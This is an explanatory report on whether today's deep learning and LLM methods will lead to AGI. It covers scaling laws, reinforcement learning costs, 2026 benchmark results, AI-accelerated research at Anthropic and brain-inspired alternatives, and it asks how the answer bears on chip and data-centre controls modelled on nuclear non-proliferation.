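# Whether current deep learning leads to AGI, and what the answer means for forecasts and non-proliferation

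## The disagreement and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do, without human help, roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some researchers expect it to come from the methods behind today's AI systems, made larger and extended in familiar ways. Others expect it to come from a kind of learning program that nobody has discovered yet, to which today's systems contribute little. The answer matters to any government that wants to slow or control AI, because the most practical controls apply to specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Those controls work best if AGI requires a very large number of chips.

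A 2026 exchange on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, shows how the technical question arises in policy debates. It began with a short post about halting AI by Adam Scholl, a researcher at Missing Measures. He argued that training an AI system is now so inefficient that bans on AI data centres or on powerful graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing, might seriously slow progress. He considered such controls about as light as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, and wanted humanity to use them while light controls might still be enough. But he did not expect them to work for good, because he thinks it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. He expected that only a far more burdensome and intrusive regime could prevent one indefinitely.

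One participant objected that governments could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Another guessed that such a restriction would greatly slow the visible products and the last stretch of engineering, but would slow the core research leading to AGI barely, or at best somewhat. This participant said they were assuming that the learning programs of 2026 are not very relevant to AGI. The reply was that anyone who believes this should predict different effects from the same policy, and that this belief was probably the crux of the disagreement. Another commenter, arguing about whether expensive chips should run only approved code, explained their position by a similar belief. They gave more weight than others did to the chance that theorists would find a much more efficient method with hardly any experiments.

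These are hedged forum comments, some made with low confidence, and they settle nothing about AI. They are useful because most of the participants agreed that superintelligence is dangerous and that slowing down would be good, but still disagreed about what a chip ban would achieve. Much of that disagreement came from their different beliefs about machine learning.

### How current systems learn

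A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Numbers that represent an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule, which lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. Deep learning uses networks with many layers.

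Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss *L*. It then calculates, for every weight *w*, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This slope is the gradient, ∂*L*/∂*w*. Finally it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

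*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network translates a sentence or recognises a face. The procedure finds weights that happen to do the job, which is one reason why people who understand the procedure perfectly well can still disagree about how far it will go.

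A large language model (LLM) is a network of this kind trained on text, usually with a 2017 design called the transformer. It first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was 1 in 100. Because human writing contains arithmetic, computer code, arguments and gossip, a model can only reduce its loss by capturing some of the regularities behind all of them.

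Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, which are scored by people or by automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In recent systems, this stage also teaches the model to write out long reasoning before it answers, so that more computation when the model is used produces better answers. From here on, "current methods" means deep networks trained on large data sets and then by reinforcement learning.

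All of this takes arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of FLOP in a training run is its training compute, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works. For the text-prediction stage of an LLM there is a standard rule of thumb,

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is training compute, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the network processes a token, and calculating the gradients costs about twice as much as that again, which gives the six.

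Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so one chip would need about 475 years and ten thousand chips about 17 days. At $40,000 a chip, the price that the blogger Scott Alexander gives in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), ten thousand chips cost $400 million, not including the building, cooling or electricity. Leading developers have gone well beyond a run of this size. Every proposal to control AI through its hardware depends on the fact that such runs need large, expensive facilities.

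Besides the final training run, researchers use chips to run many smaller tests to find out which ideas work. The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute. Some of those ideas let a developer reach the same ability with less training compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. How far better methods can reduce the compute needed for a given ability is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

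### What would count as AGI

The definition at the head of this section describes AGI by the work it can do. Other writers require more. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes AGI as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as a human does and at a human level of competence. A system that could do nearly every job when it was released might meet a definition based on output but fail one that requires it to learn a new trade as an apprentice does. Some disagreements about whether current methods "lead to AGI" arise partly because people are using different definitions.

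Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The LessWrong exchange began with superintelligence and moved to AGI without much comment, as such discussions often do. Many participants in these discussions expect superintelligence to follow AGI fairly soon, because an AI system that can do all intellectual work can also do AI research. This expectation does not follow from the definitions alone.

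### A range of positions

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander treats the history of AI methods as a family tree, which is more useful than dividing people into those who believe in LLMs and those who do not. The tree branches at early neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a simple layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and written-out reasoning in 2024. Any two of today's chatbots share a very recent ancestor. Alexander asks how recent an ancestor a new paradigm will share with them, if AGI needs one.

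Set against the positions that people actually hold, his tree gives roughly the following.

| Latest ancestor that AGI shares with today's LLMs | What AGI would keep | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot training (2022) or written-out reasoning (2024) | Nearly everything, at larger scale and with improvements of familiar kinds | Central view |
| The transformer (2017) | The basic design, with changes to how the model learns or remembers | Central or intermediate view, depending on how large the changes are |
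| Modern deep learning (about 2010) | Many-layered networks trained by gradients, in a different design | Intermediate view |
| Early neural networks (1950s and 1960s), or nothing | At most the general idea of a network of simple units | Irrelevance view |

The central view is that current methods, with extensions of familiar kinds, are the main route to AGI. People can hold this view without thinking that present-day LLMs are close to AGI. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a sceptic tries to state the argument he believes they are making: AI systems have recently begun to perform many new tasks, and although they may still do much worse on truly novel or creative ones, existing research programs will very soon produce new architectures. On this account, the forecast is about what research will produce, so pointing to something today's models cannot do does not refute it.

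On the intermediate view, AGI will still use deep learning but will need one or more major additions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a candidate in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist told him and an AI researcher that her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem for deep learning and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this exchange showed where he differs from people who expect an economic transformation within a few years. He argues that most jobs require many skills specific to one company or setting, and that AI systems don't yet have a robust and efficient way to learn them. In his view, human workers are valuable precisely because they take less effort to train. If he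 is right, LLMs lack the ability to keep learning on the job. His story doesn't show whether adding that ability would take a modest extension of current methods or a deep change to them.

The essay on unsolved research problems gives a longer list: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalisation and reliability. It claims that LLMs have made no progress on any of the six, which is a much stronger claim than Patel's, and that each needs basic research whose pace is hard to predict. Someone could accept all six gaps and still expect deep networks to fill them, so the list alone does not show how much AGI will have in common with current deep learning.

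Many prominent critics of LLMs expect something like that. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the first AGI systems may well use deep learning but will not be LLMs, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects a combination of insights from deep learning with something else. Neither holds the irrelevance view, that AGI will rest on an undiscovered learning program to which current methods contribute little. So a survey or open letter in which experts doubt that LLMs will become AGI is evidence against only the top row of the table.

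Alexander thinks the common ancestor will be fairly recent. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one and already has general intelligence. He thinks it will probably use deep learning too, because deep learning looks like a reasonable way to implement the brain's learning on computer hardware. The argument from the brain supports the oldest ancestor on his list well, but supports the later ones much less. He grants that deep learning is not exactly analogous to the brain, and someone who holds the irrelevance view can agree that AGI will be some sort of network but deny that anyone yet knows what learning rule it should use.

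The tree sorts methods by descent and leaves out how much computing they need, which matters more for policy. A method could keep deep networks but learn from so little data that it needed a thousandth of the chips, while one that abandoned deep learning could need just as many as before. Alexander uses "new paradigm" for any advance on the scale of the transformer. This report uses the term more narrowly, for a learning method different enough that today's relation between computing power and ability no longer holds.

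### The nuclear comparison

People who propose to control AI through its hardware usually have nuclear weapons in mind. Non-proliferation means keeping the means to build a dangerous technology from spreading, and for nuclear weapons it rests on a 1968 treaty. The five states that had acknowledged nuclear weapons at the time could join as nuclear powers. All other members promised not to build any, in return for a promise of help with civil nuclear energy and a pledge, still unfulfilled, to work towards disarmament. The arrangement is workable because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon typically uses uranium enriched to around 90%. Enriching uranium that far takes a plant with hundreds or thousands of centrifuges. The alternative, plutonium, is produced in reactors and has to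 be separated in a heavily shielded chemical plant.

Member states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear sites and material to the IAEA. Its inspectors visit the sites, take measurements, compare them with the state's accounts, and leave seals and cameras behind. An undeclared enrichment plant is a violation whatever its stated purpose. The regime can work even though the basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, because a government or terrorist group that has the knowledge still can't build a bomb without the material.

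Advanced AI chips share some properties with enriched uranium. Few factories can make them, they are expensive, and a large data centre uses so much power and gives off so much heat that it is hard to hide. As Alexander describes it, Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, would therefore require chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips to register with governments and submit to inspections. The resemblance is limited because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the amount of computing needed for a given level of AI ability, while physics sets the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb of a given design.

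The technical dispute matters to the political one because it affects whether governments can detect work on AGI. They can watch for it much as they watch for enrichment plants if it needs industrial amounts of computing, but not if it mainly needs an idea, which requires no building or power supply. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes nearly the same distinction in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on whether making people more intelligent would raise or lower the danger from AI. He calls research that relies on big training runs "Red" and blue-sky research "Blue", and admits that the division is rough. He considers Red research more likely, at any given moment, to set off a runaway improvement in AI, and its need for energy and chips makes it possible to detect and regulate. Blue research is more likely to contribute to AGI in the longer run, but it is hard to detect or even define because people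 can do it on consumer computers and in conversation.

Stated this simply, the inference conflates the computing needed to discover a method with the computing needed to use it. Researchers might need years of large experiments to find a method that then runs on modest hardware. Limits on chips would then have to take effect before the discovery to work. Alternatively, a few theorists might find a method using only ordinary computers but still need a data centre to turn it into AGI. Inspectors would then miss the discovery but could still detect the training run.

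## The case that current methods lead to AGI

People who hold the central view usually argue that models predict text better as developers use more training compute, and that better prediction has brought wider abilities. They add that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers teaches models to solve problems, and that models solve harder problems when they can reason at length. Models that are good at programming and research can then help build their successors, which they expect to speed up the other steps. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. The claim that models will speed up AI research matters most for how soon AGI might come, and it is the hardest for outsiders to check.

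### Prediction improves with compute

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and plotted their loss against training compute. The points fell close to a power law,

*L* = *a* / *C*ᵇ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. For transformers, *b* came out at about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore divides the loss by about 1.12 (ten to the power 0.05). A model with a loss of 3.0 would reach 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. In terms of probability, it would go from giving the correct next token about 5% to giving it about 12%, on a geometric average. Later versions of the formula add a constant, because some of what people write is unpredictable however large the model is.

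With this law, developers can train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before they pay to train it. The law also implies steeply diminishing returns, since each further cut in the loss by the same percentage costs ten times as much as the one before. Nobody can tell from the formula which abilities a model will have at a given loss. For example, a model can lower its average loss by learning rarer facts and phrases without getting better at anything its users want.

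The evidence that lower loss brings wider ability is historical. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to multiplying the compute for text prediction by about a million. New abilities appeared even though the developers did more or less the same thing at each size. This kind of scaling has since slowed. GPT-4.5 used about ten times more compute than GPT-4, and OpenAI quietly retired it.

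A scaling law also applies to a particular method. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects AGI to come from a different, brain-like kind of learning program, points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that the 2020 paper has different curves for transformers and for an older design, the LSTM. He concludes that today's curves are irrelevant to whatever comes next. This seems right, but it does little to weaken the central view, whose supporters expect to keep using roughly the current method.

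### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

When training on text prediction began to bring smaller improvements, developers turned to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. This training does not require good solutions written in advance, so the model can find methods that are not in its training data. It also encourages long reasoning, which helps because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens applies more computation to the problem.

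Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning will soon become impractical to scale. He uses two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, against computing power on a logarithmic scale. The score rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times more computing at run time, but only from about 33% to about 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. The second slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times (100 × 100) as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's curve for a later model, o3, has a similar slope.

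Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning gives the model little to learn from. In text prediction the model gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then find out only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that text prediction gives the model more than ten thousand times as much to learn from per FLOP of training.

This inefficiency hardly mattered at first because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning. Suppose text prediction uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. But once reinforcement learning also uses 100, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 200 to 1,100. In October 2025 Ord thought that the leading developers were near that point. The remaining option would be to let models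 reason for longer, which costs money every time somebody uses them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning productive, but is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing axes of the o1 graphs and the slopes come from few data points. A better training algorithm can also change the slope. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one.

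Epoch also expects the cost of long reasoning to fall quickly. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months. Epoch very roughly estimates that, for AI in general, the cost of a fixed level of ability falls fivefold to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch grants that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

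The reply addresses Ord's worry about cost better than his worry about progress. A lower price for last year's abilities doesn't show how developers will reach next year's. The results of the following twelve months are better evidence on that question. They make it hard to argue that the poor returns Ord described stopped progress, though they don't show that he was wrong about the slope.

### The results of 2026

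ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games. The best AI model at release scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions.

Those conditions concern the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% there. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in this second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored at full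 effort in the standard one. The widely repeated comparison with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, sets Astra's 99.9% in the second harness against Sol's 7.8% in the standard one.

One can fairly object that engineers supplied part of the ability, but they added only general ways to keep track of earlier work, with no hints about the games. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the same kind of change greatly improved Sol's results. It seems that models could often work out unfamiliar rules but lost track of what they had learned.

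The number of actions Astra took may be better evidence than its scores. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here, and many critics of deep learning regard slow learning from experience as its central fault. But the games are closed and deterministic, and learning one is much easier than learning a job over several months. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation and says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

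Results in mathematics changed just as quickly. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest part, was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on a version of the test that Epoch had corrected in the meantime. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, rose more steadily. Its highest score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year and close to the pace since 2024. A single benchmark can therefore go from nearly impossible to nearly solved within months while overall progress, by this measure, continues at about the same pace.

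### Measuring the length of tasks

The trend that supporters of the central view cite most often comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the probability *p* that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time *t*:

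*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. It also averages over very different cases. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

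According to the 2025 paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By May 2026 the best models were beyond the range the test could measure reliably, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had introduced an enlarged set of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, so a few faulty tasks could substantially change the highest measurements.

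Time horizons are also uncertain because estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks are uncertain. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Such a correction would affect the trend less than its size suggests. If horizons double every four months, a 30% reduction equals about two months of progress, and a 60% reduction a little over five.

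*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that METR published in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that recent models including Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The exponential trend therefore continued on the harder test.

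### From benchmarks to general ability

A model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do a week of somebody's job. METR's human testers have little background on a task, like a new employee or a freelancer, while most professionals rely on what they already know about a project. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

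Models' ability also varies greatly between fields. In a January note, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. But METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, which suggests that the weaker fields are more likely to be behind than to have reached a limit. If horizons doubled every four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times would take about two years to close. This assumes that the weaker field improves at that rate, which may not be true of work that nobody can score automatically.

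*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are narrow, but one would expect this weakness from the way the models learn. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check immediately whether an answer is correct, and it is much harder to apply to a choice of research direction whose value may not be clear for a year.

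In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, progress on benchmarks will be a poor guide to progress in real research work. However, the data cover only a few months, and people may give models harder and vaguer tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

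Scott Alexander argues the opposite in *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He says models are already clever enough in one sense, since they can answer quantum physics questions that are harder than most office work, but they are held back because they get confused, invent things, show little initiative and lack awareness of their situation. He thinks these qualities are improving about as fast as the measurable ones, but calls this a subjective impression. He says he could be wrong if, for example, progress slows near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from, or if notes and other workarounds substitute poorly for real memory. The ARC-AGI-3 results somewhat weaken the second worry, at least for tasks as short as a game. Overall, the benchmarks support the claim that current methods can master almost any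 task with a quick and reliable check. There is much less evidence that this will carry over to the rest of intellectual work.

### AI systems in AI research

AI research is an especially important case because it combines largely checkable work, such as writing code and running experiments, with the less checkable work of deciding what to try. If AI systems speed up the whole process, the trends above should steepen.

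The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026), but METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

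METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, Anthropic improved at twice its old pace, and would have improved at about 1.2 times that old pace without AI. People still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

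In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by much less, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run and for colleagues to decide what to do next.

Anthropic was more cautious in public, reporting in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, though its range is so wide that the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters little. According to KSL's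 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

More seriously, outsiders cannot check the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, and METR says much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The benchmarks behind the estimate favour tasks that are easy to verify, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on models the public has never seen. The blogger TheZvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*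 that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Adding the newest internal models raised Anthropic's measured speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The steady rise of Epoch's public index is therefore consistent with METR's finding but does not independently support it.

A doubled pace would bring AGI nearer without setting off a runaway process. AI research can keep accelerating on its own only if each improvement in the models speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. Alexander regards whether this will happen as one of the biggest gaps in his own picture. Nobody knows how progress behaves when research talent is abundant and computing power is scarce, and he thinks the process could stall for lack of compute or become extremely fast. The answer depends partly on how many improvements need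 large experiments, and *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the biggest ones historically did. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

### Could current systems find a missing method?

Even if the critics are right that no LLM will ever become AGI, current methods might still lead to it, because LLM agents could discover whatever new paradigm is needed. This bridge argument assumes less capable models than the claim that LLMs will become AGI themselves. The agents would need to be very good at only one kind of research, and would not need to run a company or learn a trade. Programs can also partly check that research. For example, a program can train a small network with a proposed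 learning rule and measure how well it learns, so agents could try far more ideas than people can.

Alexander makes a related argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He says companies have little reason to risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs still turn more computing into better results. If that stopped, he expects a few months of confusion in which companies would try out proposals they already had. The winning proposal could use the data centres built for LLMs, so progress would continue from about where it had stopped. He also expects AI systems to join a research workforce that is already growing very quickly. His argument requires a suitable idea to exist already when companies start looking, though it doesn't require AI to make the discovery. If the missing idea is one that nobody is close to, companies may not find it in a few months, even with idle data centres and a large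 budget.

Byrnes has two replies to the bridge argument. First, he disagrees with its prediction. He expects LLMs to help people find the new paradigm, but only as other research tools have helped, such as Google, arXiv (the site where researchers share papers) and PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks). METR's findings are some evidence against this comparison, because if AI use accounts for most of a doubling in the pace of research at a leading company, it is already an unusually powerful tool. However, that doubling is in work on improving LLMs, done by people who know roughly what they are trying to build. Discovering a different kind of learning program would depend more on judging which strange ideas deserve a year of work, and the models' failure to design one useful evaluation suggests that they are still weak at such judgements. Byrnes may therefore understate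 how much LLMs help research in general but still be right about how much they would help find a new paradigm.

His other reply is that he is not sure he would care if the prediction were true. He regards the period before the new paradigm as the lesser problem, and one that most alignment researchers are already working on, so he prefers to study what happens afterwards. That is sensible for a researcher who studies the later systems, but a government deciding whether to limit chips has more reason to care. If finding the new method takes LLM agents running in large data centres, limits on those data centres would delay the discovery, even if the method could then run on a single gaming computer.

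## The case that AGI needs a different kind of learning program

Researchers who doubt the central view disagree about what current methods lack and how much of deep learning their replacement would still use. Some argue that LLMs cannot do something general intelligence requires, however much computing power they are given. Others argue only that LLMs do it inefficiently, using far more data or computation than a person needs. If only the second claim is true, LLMs could still become AGI, but doing so would be expensive. The irrelevance view requires the first claim, plus some reason to think developers could not fix the problem by adding a component to existing systems.

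### The brain as an existence proof

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes's example of AGI is an AI system that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. Today's systems can do parts of this job, but people have to assign the parts and keep the project on course. People can do the whole job without outside help, so Byrnes concludes that at least one algorithm can do such work. He expects that LLMs never will, even with further kinds of training and better software around them, though he adds that he could be wrong.

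Byrnes's evidence for a better algorithm is the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. On his account, it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts in a random state and is built from about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. The same kind of tissue learns to see, to speak and to do physics. Evolution had little time to change the brain after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and the ability to design rockets gave no advantage on the African savannah. Yet people with one brain design invented farming, science and computers. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the six layers do. Byrnes points out that anyone with a correct and complete theory could turn it into a program with the abilities of the cortex, but that people have so far built only toy simulations.

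He expects the algorithm to be fairly simple, partly because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. The genome's size is only weak evidence for this. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the strengths of the roughly 100 trillion connections in an adult brain, so learning must supply most of what an adult knows. But it is a very large amount of space for a learning algorithm, since the training code for a small transformer fits in a few hundred lines. Even if only a small part of the genome concerns the brain, that part has room for thousands of separate tricks, so someone who thinks AGI needs many ideas that are hard to discover could cite the same figure.

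Byrnes also infers from the brain how such an algorithm would behave. He expects it to learn each new industry or robot without further research to adapt it, just as a person gets better at controlling an unfamiliar robot within hours without having their brain redesigned. Many people who expect AGI soon think instead that this research will be needed and that AI systems will do it.

A common reply is that comparing a child with an untrained network is unfair. Evolution selected brains for hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn may already have much of what an LLM has to get from its training data. If so, training an LLM does the work of both evolution and childhood, and it is less surprising that it needs so much text. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, responded to this argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late 2025. He accepted that evolution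 may have prepared people to see and move. But he argued that mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them reliably from few examples. This suggested to him that people have a better way of learning. His answer is good but incomplete, because evolution may have supplied general habits of thought that help with both tracking an animal and solving an equation.

Even if the argument from the cortex succeeds, it shows only that another route to general intelligence exists. It doesn't rule out LLMs getting there too, by a clumsier route. Byrnes believes they can't, but says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he will not defend that belief.

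### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that somebody would probably have found a much more powerful method already if one were possible, given how much money it would make. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has argued that AI progress will be fairly gradual. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that people could have made many years earlier, but he lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize. For decades, researchers were confused about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others worked out a framework that looks simple and elegant in hindsight.

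Causal inference helps his case more than wheeled suitcases do. Wheeled suitcases show that an easy idea can go unused for a long time, but few people were looking for it, whereas large numbers of well-paid researchers are trying to improve AI. Capable people worked on causal inference, and the answer turned out to be simple. There may also be less searching for new methods in AI than the spending suggests. If companies neglect new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, as Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, most of the effort goes into refining one family of methods.

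Byrnes's main answer to the objection is that the human cortex already runs such an algorithm, so it exists whether or not anybody has written it down. He also says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how it functions, without success. That is some evidence that the discovery is difficult and won't come next year, but much weaker evidence that there is nothing to find.

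### Learning that changes the weights

Byrnes gives a more specific reason to doubt LLMs in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He argues that training a model to imitate people cannot teach it to imitate how they learn over years. He warns readers not to treat the post by itself as proof that LLMs cannot scale to superintelligence.

Byrnes uses "real" continual learning to mean an algorithm with one rule for choosing the next action and another that permanently changes the weights so that later actions are better. One example is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself from a random start, with no expert games to copy. It improved the longer it trained. Byrnes thinks that discussions of LLMs often reduce continual learning to remembering information, which leads people to propose better notes or a longer context window (the amount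 of text a model can take into account at once). He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

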